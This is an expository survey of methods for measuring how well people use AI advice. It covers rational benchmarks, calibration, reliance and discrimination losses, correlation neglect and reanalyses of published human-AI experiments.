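1. Train a predictive model on cases with known states, using the signals as inputs.
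2. Treat the model's predicted probability for each case as the agent's posterior.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected score under that probability.
4. Score the action against the actual state, and average over the cases.

In the salting problem, if the model predicts a 12% chance of frost, the agent salts, because 12% is above the 9.1% threshold. If the night stays above freezing, the agent loses ten points.

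The model must make its predictions on cases it was not trained on. A flexible model can memorize its training cases, and scoring it on them would inflate the estimate of R, just as treating each case as unique does. With cross-validation, the researcher might split the data into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every part has been predicted. The result is the score of a real decision rule that uses only the recorded signals, so on average it cannot exceed R. A weak model therefore makes the headroom look smaller than it is. Trying several models and keeping the best helps, but the researcher should confirm that model's score on fresh cases, because it may have come out ahead partly by luck.

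#### Why calibration matters

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. The agent treats the model's output as the true posterior, so a miscalibrated model can lead it to the wrong action. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance of frost on nights when the true chance is 15.87%. The agent leaves the car park unsalted and scores −15.87 on average, whereas salting would have scored −8.41.

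Guo and colleagues prove that the loss the agent could avoid by consistently swapping one action for another is at most twice the expected calibration error times the range of the payoffs. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies.

A calibrated model can still miss most of the information. In the 100 cases, a model that didn't use the AI's confidence would give the AI a 19-in-30 chance of being right in every disagreement. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, but it leads to a score of 82 when 86 is possible. Ushio and colleagues give an extreme example in which the two classes are equally common and the lowest possible error is zero. A model that always predicts 50% is calibrated, but the lowest possible error estimated from its predictions is 50%.

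Their own method averages the error that the probabilities imply, without scoring any actions. Overconfidence therefore inflates R, and underconfidence lowers it. For example, if a model assigns 99% probability to its predictions but is right 80% of the time, the estimated ceiling is 99%. To correct both errors, they use isotonic calibration, which sorts the cases by predicted probability and replaces the predictions with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the outcomes. They prove that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the sample grows, provided that the original predictions rank the cases correctly.

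Actual performance can reveal errors in these estimates. In one image dataset, a cruder calibration method put the lowest possible error well above that of a network Ushio and colleagues had trained, so the estimate had to be wrong. Similarly, R must be at least as high as any score that a person or model can repeat on new cases using the same signals.

#### How much the choice of model matters

Guo and colleagues tested three models on chest X-rays. The state was whether blood tests indicated a heart problem, and the payoff was the quadratic score 1 − (p − θ)². They trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest.

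| Model | Quadratic score | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 77.5% | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0.841 | 77.1% | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 78.9% | 0.036 | 0.076 |

They conclude that calibration error is a better guide to the quality of the estimate than accuracy or the quadratic score. The table supports this only weakly. Gradient boosting has the lowest calibration error and the highest estimated value, but the neural network has a lower estimated value than linear regression despite being better calibrated.

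The last column is also hard to reconcile with the first. The value of information is the score minus a baseline that should be the same for all three models. Subtracting it from the score gives baselines of 0.75, 0.73 and 0.78, so the two columns can't come from the same calculation on the same cases.

The highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest, so the choice of model matters. The theoretical guarantee is also loose here. Even for gradient boosting, it allows a loss of up to 0.052, about half of the estimated value.

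### Confidence intervals

Guo and colleagues estimate sampling error with the bootstrap. They draw cases at random from the sample, with replacement, to form a new sample, recalculate R0, R and B, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its 95% interval. Calculating R − B in each resample gives an interval for the headroom, and sampling error that R and B share partly cancels in the difference.

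The bootstrap does not remove bias. Treating each of the 100 cases as unique gives a bootstrap interval from about 88 to 98, which excludes the correct answer of 86.

The bootstrap also has to account for decisions that are not independent. In a worked example in the 2024 framework, 200 participants make 20 decisions each, and the bootstrap draws from the 4,000 decisions as if they were independent. But one careless participant affects 20 decisions, so the intervals are likely to be too narrow. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) has a similar problem because it pairs each participant with several AI models, and it handles this by resampling whole participants 10,000 times. When many people judge the same few cases, the researcher also needs to account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases.

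Ties between actions cause a subtler problem. In *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the average outcome if everyone received the treatment that suited them best. This average has the same form as R, and subtracting the average outcome under the best single treatment for everyone gives the value of information. They show that standard confidence intervals fail when two treatments are equally good for some share of people. At a tie, an error in either direction makes one action look better than it is, so the errors do not cancel.

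Ties are plausible with AI advice because the person and the AI may both be guessing in many hard cases. The ordinary bootstrap is also unreliable when there are ties.

Whitehouse and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth function called the softmax. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the expected scores of the actions, it equals

Σ uᵢ exp(βuᵢ) / Σ exp(βuᵢ).

This is a weighted average that favours the better actions, and β controls how strongly. With β = 10, two actions that score 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.799, close to the maximum of 0.8. Two actions that both score 0.5 give exactly 0.5, whereas another common smooth substitute for the maximum would give 0.569. The researcher can obtain valid intervals by raising β as the sample grows, even if exact ties are common, provided that near-ties are not too concentrated. The method is for data that include only the outcome of the treatment each person received.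 Most experiments on AI advice are simpler, because the researcher knows the right answer and can score every action.

### Estimating what people achieved

The simplest estimate of B is the average score of the decisions in the experiment. But participants differ in skill and improve with practice, which can distort a comparison between two explanations, for example. Researchers therefore often fit a regression model to the decisions and calculate B from its predictions.

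Guo and colleagues did this in an experiment where 421 people guessed house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Their model related the percentage error of each guess to the AI, the explanation and the round, with a separate adjustment for each participant. It also allowed for occasional wild guesses, which would otherwise have a large effect on the estimates.

A poor behavioural model overstates the headroom if it predicts worse decisions than people actually make, and understates it if it predicts better ones. In the bus reanalysis, these errors could be larger than the whole value of information.

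Mistakes about what people saw also bias R. If the researcher gives the agent a blood test that came back after the physician decided, R is too high and the physician appears to have ignored evidence she never had. If the researcher leaves out something she did see, R is too low and she appears to have used her evidence better than she did.

### When the payoffs are disputed

R depends on the scoring rule, and people may disagree about how much worse a missed disease is than a needless biopsy. One solution is to compare signals under every possible scoring rule. When the state is yes or no, Guo and colleagues show that this requires checking only one simple family, the V-shaped rules. Each has a single threshold μ, the probability at which the best action changes. For thresholds up to one half, the payoffs are:

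| Reported probability | State is yes | State is no |
|---|---|---|
| Above μ | 1 | ½ − μ / (2(1 − μ)) |
| μ or below | 0 | ½ + μ / (2(1 − μ)) |

For higher thresholds, the two states swap roles. In the salting problem, μ is 1/11, so acting gains 1 if the state is yes and loses 0.1 if it is no, the same ten-to-one ratio as the 100-point and 10-point penalties.

Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no state is equivalent to a weighted combination of V-shaped rules. So if one signal's R is at least as high as another's at every threshold, the first signal is at least as good for any payoffs, which means it ranks at least as high in Blackwell's order.

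Guo and colleagues compared five X-ray models in this way, at thresholds 0.01 apart. A Vision Transformer added the most to the radiologists' reports at every threshold, and Inception v3 added the least. A hospital could therefore choose between these models without first agreeing on how serious a missed diagnosis is. Small differences could still be due to chance, and *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) gives a statistical test of whether one forecast is better under all suitable scores.

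Two sources of information often have no overall ranking. Suppose that half of all patients have a disease. Test A flags half of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones, so a flag means certain disease and no flag leaves a one-in-three chance of it. Test B clears half of the healthy patients and none of the sick ones, so a clear result rules the disease out and any other result leaves a two-in-three chance. A doctor who treats anyone with more than a 20% chance of disease would treat every patient after test A, so only test B is useful to her. If she treats only patients with more than an 80% chance, she would treat no one after test B, so only test A is useful.

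*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls a plot of each signal's score at every threshold a Murphy diagram. If two curves cross, neither signal is better for everyone. In the paper's example with real probability forecasters, at least four each had the best score at some threshold.

A crossing can also reveal a fault in the estimation. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) notes that an ideal forecast based on more information outperforms one based on less under every suitable score, but the ranking of imperfect forecasts can depend on the score. Adding the AI's prediction to a patient's file should therefore not lower R at any threshold. If the estimate of R falls by more than sampling error can explain, the learned posterior is inaccurate.

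When no overall ranking exists, the researcher can narrow the range of payoffs. *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) points out that this allows more complete rankings. For example, if the doctors agree that the treatment threshold lies between 10% and 30%, test B is better than test A throughout that range.

The range of thresholds also matters for judging whether a single signal is worth having. Guo and colleagues propose reporting the signal's lowest value over all thresholds from 0 to 1, but that is zero for every signal, because at a threshold of 0 acting is never worse than not acting, so no information can help. The measure is useful only over thresholds that someone might actually hold.

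## Splitting the shortfall into its causes

Headroom measures how much better people could do, but it doesn't show what they should change. Someone who overrides the AI too often may only need to learn how accurate it is, whereas someone who follows it in the wrong cases needs help telling good advice from bad. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to divide the shortfall into parts with different remedies.

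### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Suppose a person in the 100-case example follows the AI in 9 of the 20 disagreements where it is confident, and in 6 of the 10 where it is unsure. Within each group, their choice is unrelated to who is right. They can expect 9 × 0.8 + 11 × 0.2 = 9.4 right answers from the confident group and 6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 4.6 from the unsure group. With the 63 right answers from the agreements, their expected score is 77. The benchmark is 86, so the headroom is 9 points.

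This person follows the AI in 15 of the 30 disagreements, while the rational agent follows it in 20, so they under-rely. To work out what that costs, Guo and colleagues imagine in their 2024 framework a rational agent that must match the person's reliance level γ but can choose the cases. Its expected score is

Rᵐ(γ) = max E[S(a(v), y)], subject to Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H] = γ,

where the maximum is over all rules a(v) for choosing between the two answers. The agent ranks the disagreements by how much better it expects the AI's answer to be than the person's. It then follows the AI from the top of the list until it has used up its quota.

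In the example, choosing the AI's answer over the person's gains 0.6 points in a confident disagreement and loses 0.4 in an unsure one. An agent with a quota of 15 spends it all on confident disagreements and scores 63 + 15 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 + 7 = 83. The headroom then splits into two parts:

- Reliance loss: R − Rᵐ = 86 − 83 = 3 points.
- Discrimination loss: Rᵐ − B = 83 − 77 = 6 points.

The reliance loss comes from five confident disagreements in which the quota forces the agent to keep the person's answer, losing 0.6 points each time. The discrimination loss comes from the six times the person followed unsure advice. For each of those, keeping their own answer and following the advice in a confident disagreement instead would gain one point, 0.4 from the first change and 0.6 from the second.

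The table shows the same split for other people who face these 100 cases, including the coin-tosser and the person who scored 81 by following the AI in 23 disagreements.

| Behaviour | Disagreements where the AI is followed | B | Rᵐ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person above | 15 | 77 | 83 | 3 | 6 |
| Coin-tosser | 15 | 78 | 83 | 3 | 5 |
| The person who scored 81 | 23 | 81 | 84.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
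| Always follows the AI | 30 | 82 | 82 | 4 | 0 |
| Always keeps own answer | 0 | 74 | 74 | 12 | 0 |

The person above is worse than a coin flip at choosing when to follow the AI, because they follow it more often when its confidence is low (60% of the time) than when it is high (45%). The person who scored 81 over-relies on the AI, but this lowers their score by only 1.2 points. Telling them to be more sceptical of the AI in general would address less than a quarter of their headroom.

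The last two rows show that a discrimination loss of zero is not evidence of skill. People who always or never follow the AI do not try to tell good advice from bad. Their loss is still zero, because at a reliance level of 0% or 100% the agent with the same quota has no choices to make and cannot do better. The signal-detection model in *Beyond AI advice* avoids this problem by measuring ability separately from response bias, a person's general reluctance to take advice. The best bias depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate, and it is neutral when they are equally accurate.

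#### Why the losses can exceed 100%

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the value of information. That value is only 4 points in the example, so the reliance loss becomes 75% and the discrimination loss 150%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the value of information covers only the distance from R0 to R, here from 82 to 86. The person's score of 77 is below R0, so their headroom is larger than that distance. This happens whenever a person would score higher by always following either their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more accurate overall.

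The percentages also grow as the value of information shrinks. If an AI is far better than the people it advises, choosing between its answers and theirs is little better than always following the AI, and a loss of one or two points can become several hundred per cent. The losses in points are easier to interpret in that case.

#### Estimating the split

A researcher should calculate Rᵐ separately for each participant, as Guo and colleagues do, because averaging reliance levels first can hide reliance loss. Suppose one participant follows the AI in 10 of the 30 disagreements, another follows it in all 30, and both choose their cases as well as possible. They score 80 and 82, so their average reliance loss is 5 points. But their average reliance level equals the rational agent's, so a calculation from that average would find no reliance loss.

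The printed procedure ranks all of a participant's trials, but it should rank only those where the person and the AI disagreed. Otherwise, an agent that has to over-rely could do its extra relying on trials where both gave the same answer. Following the AI doesn't change the answer on those trials, so over-reliance would look harmless.

Treating each case as unique also distorts the split, because the agent then effectively knows the outcomes. In the example, R rises from 86 to 93 and Rᵐ from 83 to 89, so the reliance loss grows from 3 points to 4 while the discrimination loss doubles from 6 to 12. A large discrimination loss is therefore more convincing if it also appears when signals are grouped.

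A discrimination loss can have more than one cause, even when it is estimated well. Guo and colleagues point out that a person may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right in a given case, or how likely they are to be right themselves. Their split of the shortfall does not separate these two errors, although the remedies differ: better information about the AI helps with the first, and feedback on the person's own record helps with the second.

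### When no one recorded a first answer

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that comparing people with the rational agent requires independent decisions by the person and the AI on a representative set of cases. Many workplaces show people the AI's recommendation together with the case and never collect their independent decision.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, propose an analysis for this situation. It covers yes-or-no decisions and needs only the AI's accuracy p, the final accuracy and the adherence A, which is the share of all recommendations that the person goes along with. For a given adherence, the final accuracy must lie between

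|A + p − 100%| and 100% − |A − p|.

The quality of reliance, Q, is where the actual accuracy falls in this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Accuracy can reach 100% only if A = p, so Schoeffer and colleagues call adherence above the AI's accuracy over-reliance and adherence below it under-reliance.

The person who scores 77 agrees with the AI from the start in 70 cases and follows it in another 15, so their adherence is 85%. This is higher than the AI's accuracy of 82%, so they over-rely by this rule, although they under-rely by Guo and colleagues' rule. The attainable range is 67% to 97%, so Q is 10/30, or 0.33.

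The two rules disagree because they have different targets. Matching adherence to accuracy would be ideal for someone who knew which recommendations were wrong. The rational agent doesn't know this and adheres 90% of the time, so by Schoeffer and colleagues' rule it over-relies too, with a Q of only 0.7. Their ceiling is the best result that is arithmetically possible, which may not be achievable with the information available, as the rational benchmark is. Their rule therefore cannot show whether someone should follow the AI more or less often.

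Their analysis is more useful for comparing the effects of two interventions. In their hypothetical example, an AI is 70% accurate and people follow a random half of its recommendations, so their final accuracy is 50%. One type of explanation lowers adherence to 30% and raises Q from 0.5 to 1. Another raises adherence to 90% and lowers Q to 0. Final accuracy is 60% in both cases, so the two explanations would look equivalent in a study that reported only accuracy.

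The example also shows that accuracy can rise without better judgement. People who can't tell right advice from wrong have an expected accuracy of A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p), which rises with adherence whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Anything that makes them more compliant will then raise their accuracy, but never above the AI's own.

### Belief loss and optimization loss

People can also lose points after understanding the information. Someone may read every weather forecast correctly and still salt the car park on the wrong nights because they misunderstood the payoffs. Wu and colleagues separate this failure from a failure to understand the information by calculating how much a rational agent could earn from the person's responses alone.

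This agent does not see the forecast. It sees what the person did, knows how often each response goes with each state, and chooses the best action for itself. Its expected score is the calibrated score:

C = Eₐ[ max E[S(a′, θ) | a] ],

where a is the person's response and the maximum is over the agent's own action a′. C cannot be lower than R0, because the agent can ignore the responses. It cannot be higher than R either, provided that the responses contain no information beyond the signal. The headroom then splits as follows:

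- Belief loss: R − C, the value of information that never reached the responses.
- Optimization loss: C − B, the value of information that is in the responses but that the person failed to turn into a good score.

The published versions divide both losses by the value of information, as with Guo and colleagues' losses. The table instead gives the losses in points for several people in the salting problem, where R is −5.69 and R0 is −7.96. The losses are calculated from unrounded values.

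| When the person salts | B | C | Belief loss | Optimization loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the spread is 5 degrees | −6.09 | −6.09 | 0.40 | 0 |
| On every forecast except the calmest | −6.87 | −6.87 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Every night | −9.20 | −7.96 | 2.27 | 1.25 |
| Only on the two safest kinds of night | −11.47 | −5.69 | 0 | 5.78 |

The last row shows a person who has the payoffs backwards. An agent that watched them would reach the full benchmark by doing the opposite each night, so the person has no belief loss, even though their score is far below the floor.

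#### Why yes-or-no actions reveal little

The second row is harder to interpret. The whole loss counts as belief loss because this person gives the same response, "salt", to three different forecasts, and an agent that sees only the response can't tell those forecasts apart. Yet the person may have understood every forecast and simply preferred to be cautious, which would be an optimization failure. The loss for the person who salts every night also counts entirely as belief loss, though they too might have understood and remembered every forecast.

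The problem affects any decision with two options. An agent that sees a yes-or-no response can copy it, reverse it, or ignore it and always take the same action. Ignoring it scores at most R0. On any night, the person either salts or doesn't, and reversing takes the other action, so on average B plus the score from reversing equals the sum of the two constant policies' scores, which is at most 2 × R0. If B is above R0, reversing must therefore score below R0, so copying is the agent's best option and C equals B. The optimization loss is then zero, regardless of why the person lost points.

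Asking people for probabilities avoids this problem. If the cautious person had also reported the correct chance of frost for each forecast, C calculated from those reports would be −5.69, and the loss of 1.19 points would come entirely from their choice of action. Wu and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment on hiring players for a fantasy sports team, in which participants both made yes-or-no decisions and stated probabilities. The decisions showed no optimization loss, as follows from the argument above, but the stated probabilities showed a substantial one.

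The estimation problem returns when reports are detailed, because an agent that treats each distinct report as a separate case will seem to know the outcome. Wu and colleagues therefore grouped the stated probabilities into intervals of 0.02 before calculating C.

Optimization loss can come from misunderstanding the payoffs, updating beliefs incorrectly or never having been told the prior. Wu and colleagues cannot separate these causes without measuring people's beliefs as they decide, though later work divides the decision process into more steps.

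#### Applying it to AI advice

The calibrated score divides the 9 points from the 100-case example differently. In disagreements, the AI is right 9 times out of 15 when the person follows it and 10 times out of 15 when they override it. An agent that sees only the person's choices would therefore follow the AI every time, so C is 82. This gives a belief loss of 4 points and an optimization loss of 5, compared with a discrimination loss of 6 and a reliance loss of 3.

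The difference is greater for someone who follows the AI only when it is unsure. They score 70, and an agent with their quota of ten would score 80, so their discrimination loss is 10 points. But their choices separate the two kinds of disagreement perfectly, their calibrated score is 86, and their belief loss is zero. This person needs to know what the confidence display means, which a reader could not infer from the large discrimination loss alone.

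### Marginal value and the behavioural penalty

Both of these splits explain why people fall short of the benchmark. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* asks instead whether people are better off with the advice than without it. It assumes that a person has information H and sees an AI signal A. Their answer with the advice is δ̂, and the best possible answer from the same information is δ*. With L for the loss, the framework's main theorem is

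(loss without AI) − (loss with AI) = v(A | H) − E[L(δ*, δ̂)].

The left side is the benefit of advice. The marginal value v(A | H) is how much an ideal user could reduce the loss by adding A to H. The last term is the behavioural penalty, the average distance between the ideal answer and the person's.

For squared error, the proof takes a few lines. The person's error Y − δ̂ is the sum of the unavoidable error Y − δ* and the avoidable error δ* − δ̂. The ideal answer is the average of Y given everything the person saw, so the unavoidable error averages zero whatever they saw, and the cross-term vanishes when the sum is squared. The expected loss is then

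E[(Y − δ̂)²] = E[(Y − δ*)²] + E[(δ* − δ̂)²].

Subtracting both sides from the loss without AI gives the theorem. The theorem also holds for other Bregman losses, such as the log loss for probabilities.

The behavioural penalty is the headroom on the wider benchmark, where the agent may give any answer. Advice does harm when this headroom is larger than the marginal value. The theorem assumes that the person uses H perfectly when working alone, but real people may not. Advice that corrects their mistakes in using H could help them even if its marginal value is zero.

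#### Counting the same clue twice

One common way to misuse advice is correlation neglect, treating overlapping information as independent. A doctor who reads a blood test and then sees an AI warning based on it may think two independent sources agree, even though both rely on the same test.

Suppose that a person and an AI each make an unbiased estimate of a quantity about which nothing else is known. The person's error variance is 1 and the AI's is 4. If the errors are independent, the best weights are in proportion to precision, which is one divided by the variance. That gives the person's estimate a weight of 0.8 and the AI's 0.2. The combined variance is

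0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8,

an improvement on the person's own 1.

Now suppose that the person's estimate is the average of four clues, each with an error variance of 4, and that the AI has just one of those clues. The variances are still 1 and 4, but the errors now have a covariance of 1. With the same weights, the variance becomes

0.8 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.12,

which is worse than ignoring the AI. The shared clue ends up with a weight of 0.4 and each of the other three with 0.2, although all four are equally reliable. The best weights are 1 for the person and 0 for the AI, with a variance of 1. The marginal value of the advice is zero, the behavioural penalty is 0.12, and the person is worse off by 0.12.

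The next table keeps the variances at 1 and 4 but varies λ, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person always uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Overlap λ | Best possible variance | Person's variance | Marginal value | Penalty | Benefit of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| 0.625 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0 |
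| 1 | 1.000 | 1.120 | 0 | 0.120 | −0.120 |

Overlap reduces what the AI can add and increases the loss from the person's mistake of treating its advice as independent. This second loss is always the smaller of the two, but its share of the total grows from about 14% at an overlap of 0.5 to 38% at full overlap.

#### What happens as the AI improves

The framework gives a general formula for the expected loss of a person who neglects correlation. Let τ0 be the precision of the prior, τH that of the person's information and τA that of the AI's, and let T be their sum. The loss is

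1/T + 2λτA/T².

The person believes their loss is 1/T, and the other term is the extra loss caused by overlap. Comparing the formula with the loss of the person alone, 1/(τ0 + τH), and of the AI alone, 1/(τ0 + τA), shows which arrangement is best. Advice always helps the person if λ is below one half, but if λ is above one half, it helps only if the AI's precision exceeds (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1).

With τ0 and τH both equal to 1, the best arrangement depends on the AI's precision as follows.

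| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | Below 2.19 | Above 2.19 |
| 0.6 | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 0.9 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

At an overlap of 0.6, a weak AI makes the person do worse, a better one produces complementary performance, and an AI about a fifth more precise than the person does better alone. At 0.9, combining the two is never the best choice. With a rational person, the AI alone never does better than the combination, because someone who weighs the advice correctly can't do worse than the AI.

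In the table, overlap stays fixed as the AI improves. This relies on the framework's assumption that the AI draws its clues at random from a large pool. If the person already knows 30% of the pool, they will know about 30% of the AI's clues, however many it draws. New sensors or new kinds of records would change the pool and therefore the overlap.

The framework's assumptions do not fully support its conclusion that replacing the person eventually becomes unavoidable if people do not learn to use advice better. The threshold for replacement is never below the person's own precision, so the AI will not reach it if its pool runs out before it matches the person. This could happen if, for example, much of what a doctor knows never reaches the records.

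### Trust and awareness of overlap

Kong, Lyu and colleagues later extended their model to yes-or-no decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026). They describe a person by two traits. Awareness, α, runs from 0 for someone who ignores overlap to 1 for someone who perceives it correctly. Trust, β, is 1 for someone who gives the AI's evidence full weight and less than 1 for someone who discounts it.

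The person adds up the evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". With τH and τA now measuring how much evidence each side has, the weights on the person's and the AI's log-odds are

w_H = (τH − αλτA) / (τH − α²λ²τA) and w_A = βτH(1 − αλ) / (τH − α²λ²τA).

The person answers "yes" if the weighted sum is positive. If they ignore overlap in the evidence, w_H is always 1 and w_A is always β. If they are fully aware of it, w_A changes with the amount of overlap. To estimate both traits from this difference, Kong and colleagues pair the same group of workers with two AIs that have different amounts of overlap.

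They divide the loss of accuracy into two costs that always add up to the total. Writing Acc(α, β) for the person's accuracy:

- Correlation-neglect cost: Acc(1, 1) − Acc(α, 1).
- Undertrust cost: Acc(α, 1) − Acc(α, β).

They attribute Guo and colleagues' reliance loss to trust, and the discrimination loss to awareness. The match is only approximate, because low trust alone can make people follow the AI in the wrong cases. Suppose that the AI and a person have independent evidence, and the person gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight. In one disagreement, the AI is 99% sure of its answer and the person is 90% sure of the opposite. The AI has a 92% chance of being right, but the person keeps their own answer. In a second disagreement, the AI is 60% sure and the person is 52% sure. The AI has a 58% chance of being right, and the person follows it. A rational agent allowed to follow the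 AI only once would do so in the first disagreement, so part of the person's loss is discrimination loss.

Evidence that people neglect the correlation between their own information and AI advice is mixed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes earlier work in which the model that best fitted radiologists' judgements combined this neglect with too little weight on the AI's advice. In the paper's own experiment on guessing ages from photographs, two other rules fitted better than that model. Kong and colleagues' data rule out complete neglect but give little indication of its degree, because the overlap in their experiment was small.

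### Repairing one loss can change another

Guo and colleagues warn that trying to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other. In the 100-case example, persuading the person to follow the AI in 20 disagreements instead of 15 would remove the reliance loss of 3 points, but it wouldn't necessarily raise their score by 3. If they follow the AI a third more often in both groups, they accept 12 confident answers and 8 unsure ones, and score 78. That is a gain of only one point, because the discrimination loss rises from 6 points to 8. To gain all 3 points, they would have to accept five more confident answers and no more unsure ones, which requires the skill they lack.

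Two errors can also offset each other. Suppose that, in Kong and colleagues' model with τH = 1 and τA = 0.25, the person already has all of the AI's evidence. Alone, they are right 76.0% of the time. If they neglect the overlap, their accuracy is 74.8% when they trust the AI fully and 75.9% when they give it only a quarter of its weight. The loss from correlation neglect is then 1.2 points, and the loss from undertrust is −1.1 points. Teaching this person to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, would lower their accuracy.

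The size of each loss also depends on the order of the calculation. Kong and colleagues restore trust before awareness. If a researcher restored awareness first, the person would rightly ignore the AI, and their level of trust would make no difference. The total loss would still be 0.1 points, but all of it would be attributed to correlation neglect and none to undertrust. The parts are best read as the gains from making these corrections in a particular order.

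Changing the AI can also change the losses. Kong and colleagues suggest training it to supply what people lack, which reduces overlap. If the AI in this example had the same amount of evidence but none of it overlapped with the person's, full trust would give an accuracy of 78.5% and quarter trust 77.2%. Quarter trust would then be 1.3 points less accurate than full trust, instead of 1.1 points more accurate as before.

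## What experiments with AI advice show

On average, people do better with AI advice than without it, but not as well as the better of the person and the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. The paper measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. By this measure, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone.

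When the agent chooses between two answers, the rational baseline, R0, is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The meta-analysis therefore compares people with R0 and doesn't measure R, the best score they could achieve with the advice. Suppose that in two experiments the AI alone scores 87% and people with its advice score 80%. If R is 88% in the first, people could do only slightly better than by letting the AI decide. If R is 97% in the second, people who learned which advice to trust could beat the AI by ten points. Both experiments would contribute the same kind of negative result to the meta-analysis's average.

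The result also depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%.

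Some of this reversal would happen even if people judged advice equally well in both tasks. *Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for the accuracy of a person with advice, assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are independent:

p_H p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − F) + (1 − p_H) p_AI H.

Here p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and the AI alone. H is how often the person takes the advice when only the AI is right, and F is how often the person takes it when only the person is right. If H were 60% and F were 30% in both tasks, people with advice would score 83% on the birds, higher than either the person or the AI alone, and 70% on the reviews, lower than the better of the two. But people actually scored 90% on the birds, which would take something like an H of 80% and an F of 10%, so they were probably better at judging the advice in the task they were good at.

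In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing explanations or the AI's confidence, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. That suggestion may be premature, because the meta-analysis cannot separate experiments where R barely exceeds R0 from those where the gap is larger.

### Adding the ceiling to three older experiments

In their 2024 framework, Guo and colleagues used the original data from three experiments to calculate the missing upper limit on performance. Their main figures use the estimate of R that tends to be too high, and an appendix repeats the analysis with grouped signals.

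#### An AI that was too good

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by other online workers. The AI was a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Though primitive by current standards, it correctly classified 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each group of 80 people received a different kind of help. Each person judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every right answer.

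| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heat map of important words | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *AI alone* | *87.0%* |

Lai and Tan concluded that people did better the more the AI intervened. Guo and colleagues point out that every group scored below R0 and that R was only slightly above R0. The gap between R and R0 is small because a rational agent would rarely have reason to side with the person over the AI. If people's answers are unrelated to the AI's errors, the AI is right in about 86% of disagreements. The agent would need good evidence that a particular review was among the other 14% before siding with the person, and people who score 51% on their own provide almost none. The experiment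 was therefore poorly suited to finding complementary performance, whatever explanation people saw.

The heat maps seem to have worked mainly by making people defer to the AI. People who saw a heat map followed the AI on 78.7% of reviews and achieved an accuracy of 72.5%, slightly above the 71.2% they would have achieved by following it on a random 78.7%. Even heat maps that highlighted random words made people follow the AI more often.

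Guo and colleagues found a similar reliance loss in the group that saw heat maps and the group that saw the AI's accuracy, but a smaller discrimination loss in the second group. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognize when the AI was likely to be better than they were. This explanation is puzzling because the screen showed the same 87% for every review. The split between the two losses is also uncertain. People who saw the AI's answers never gave a first answer of their own, so the benchmark uses first answers from people who worked without the AI.

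#### An AI about as good as the people

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised, which gave them a better chance of doing better together than either did alone. One of the tasks used four-option questions from the LSAT. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw explanations for its top answer, its top two, or one or the other depending on the question. In every group, people with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone, and explanations made no significant difference overall. Explanations raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong, so the researchers suspected over-reliance.

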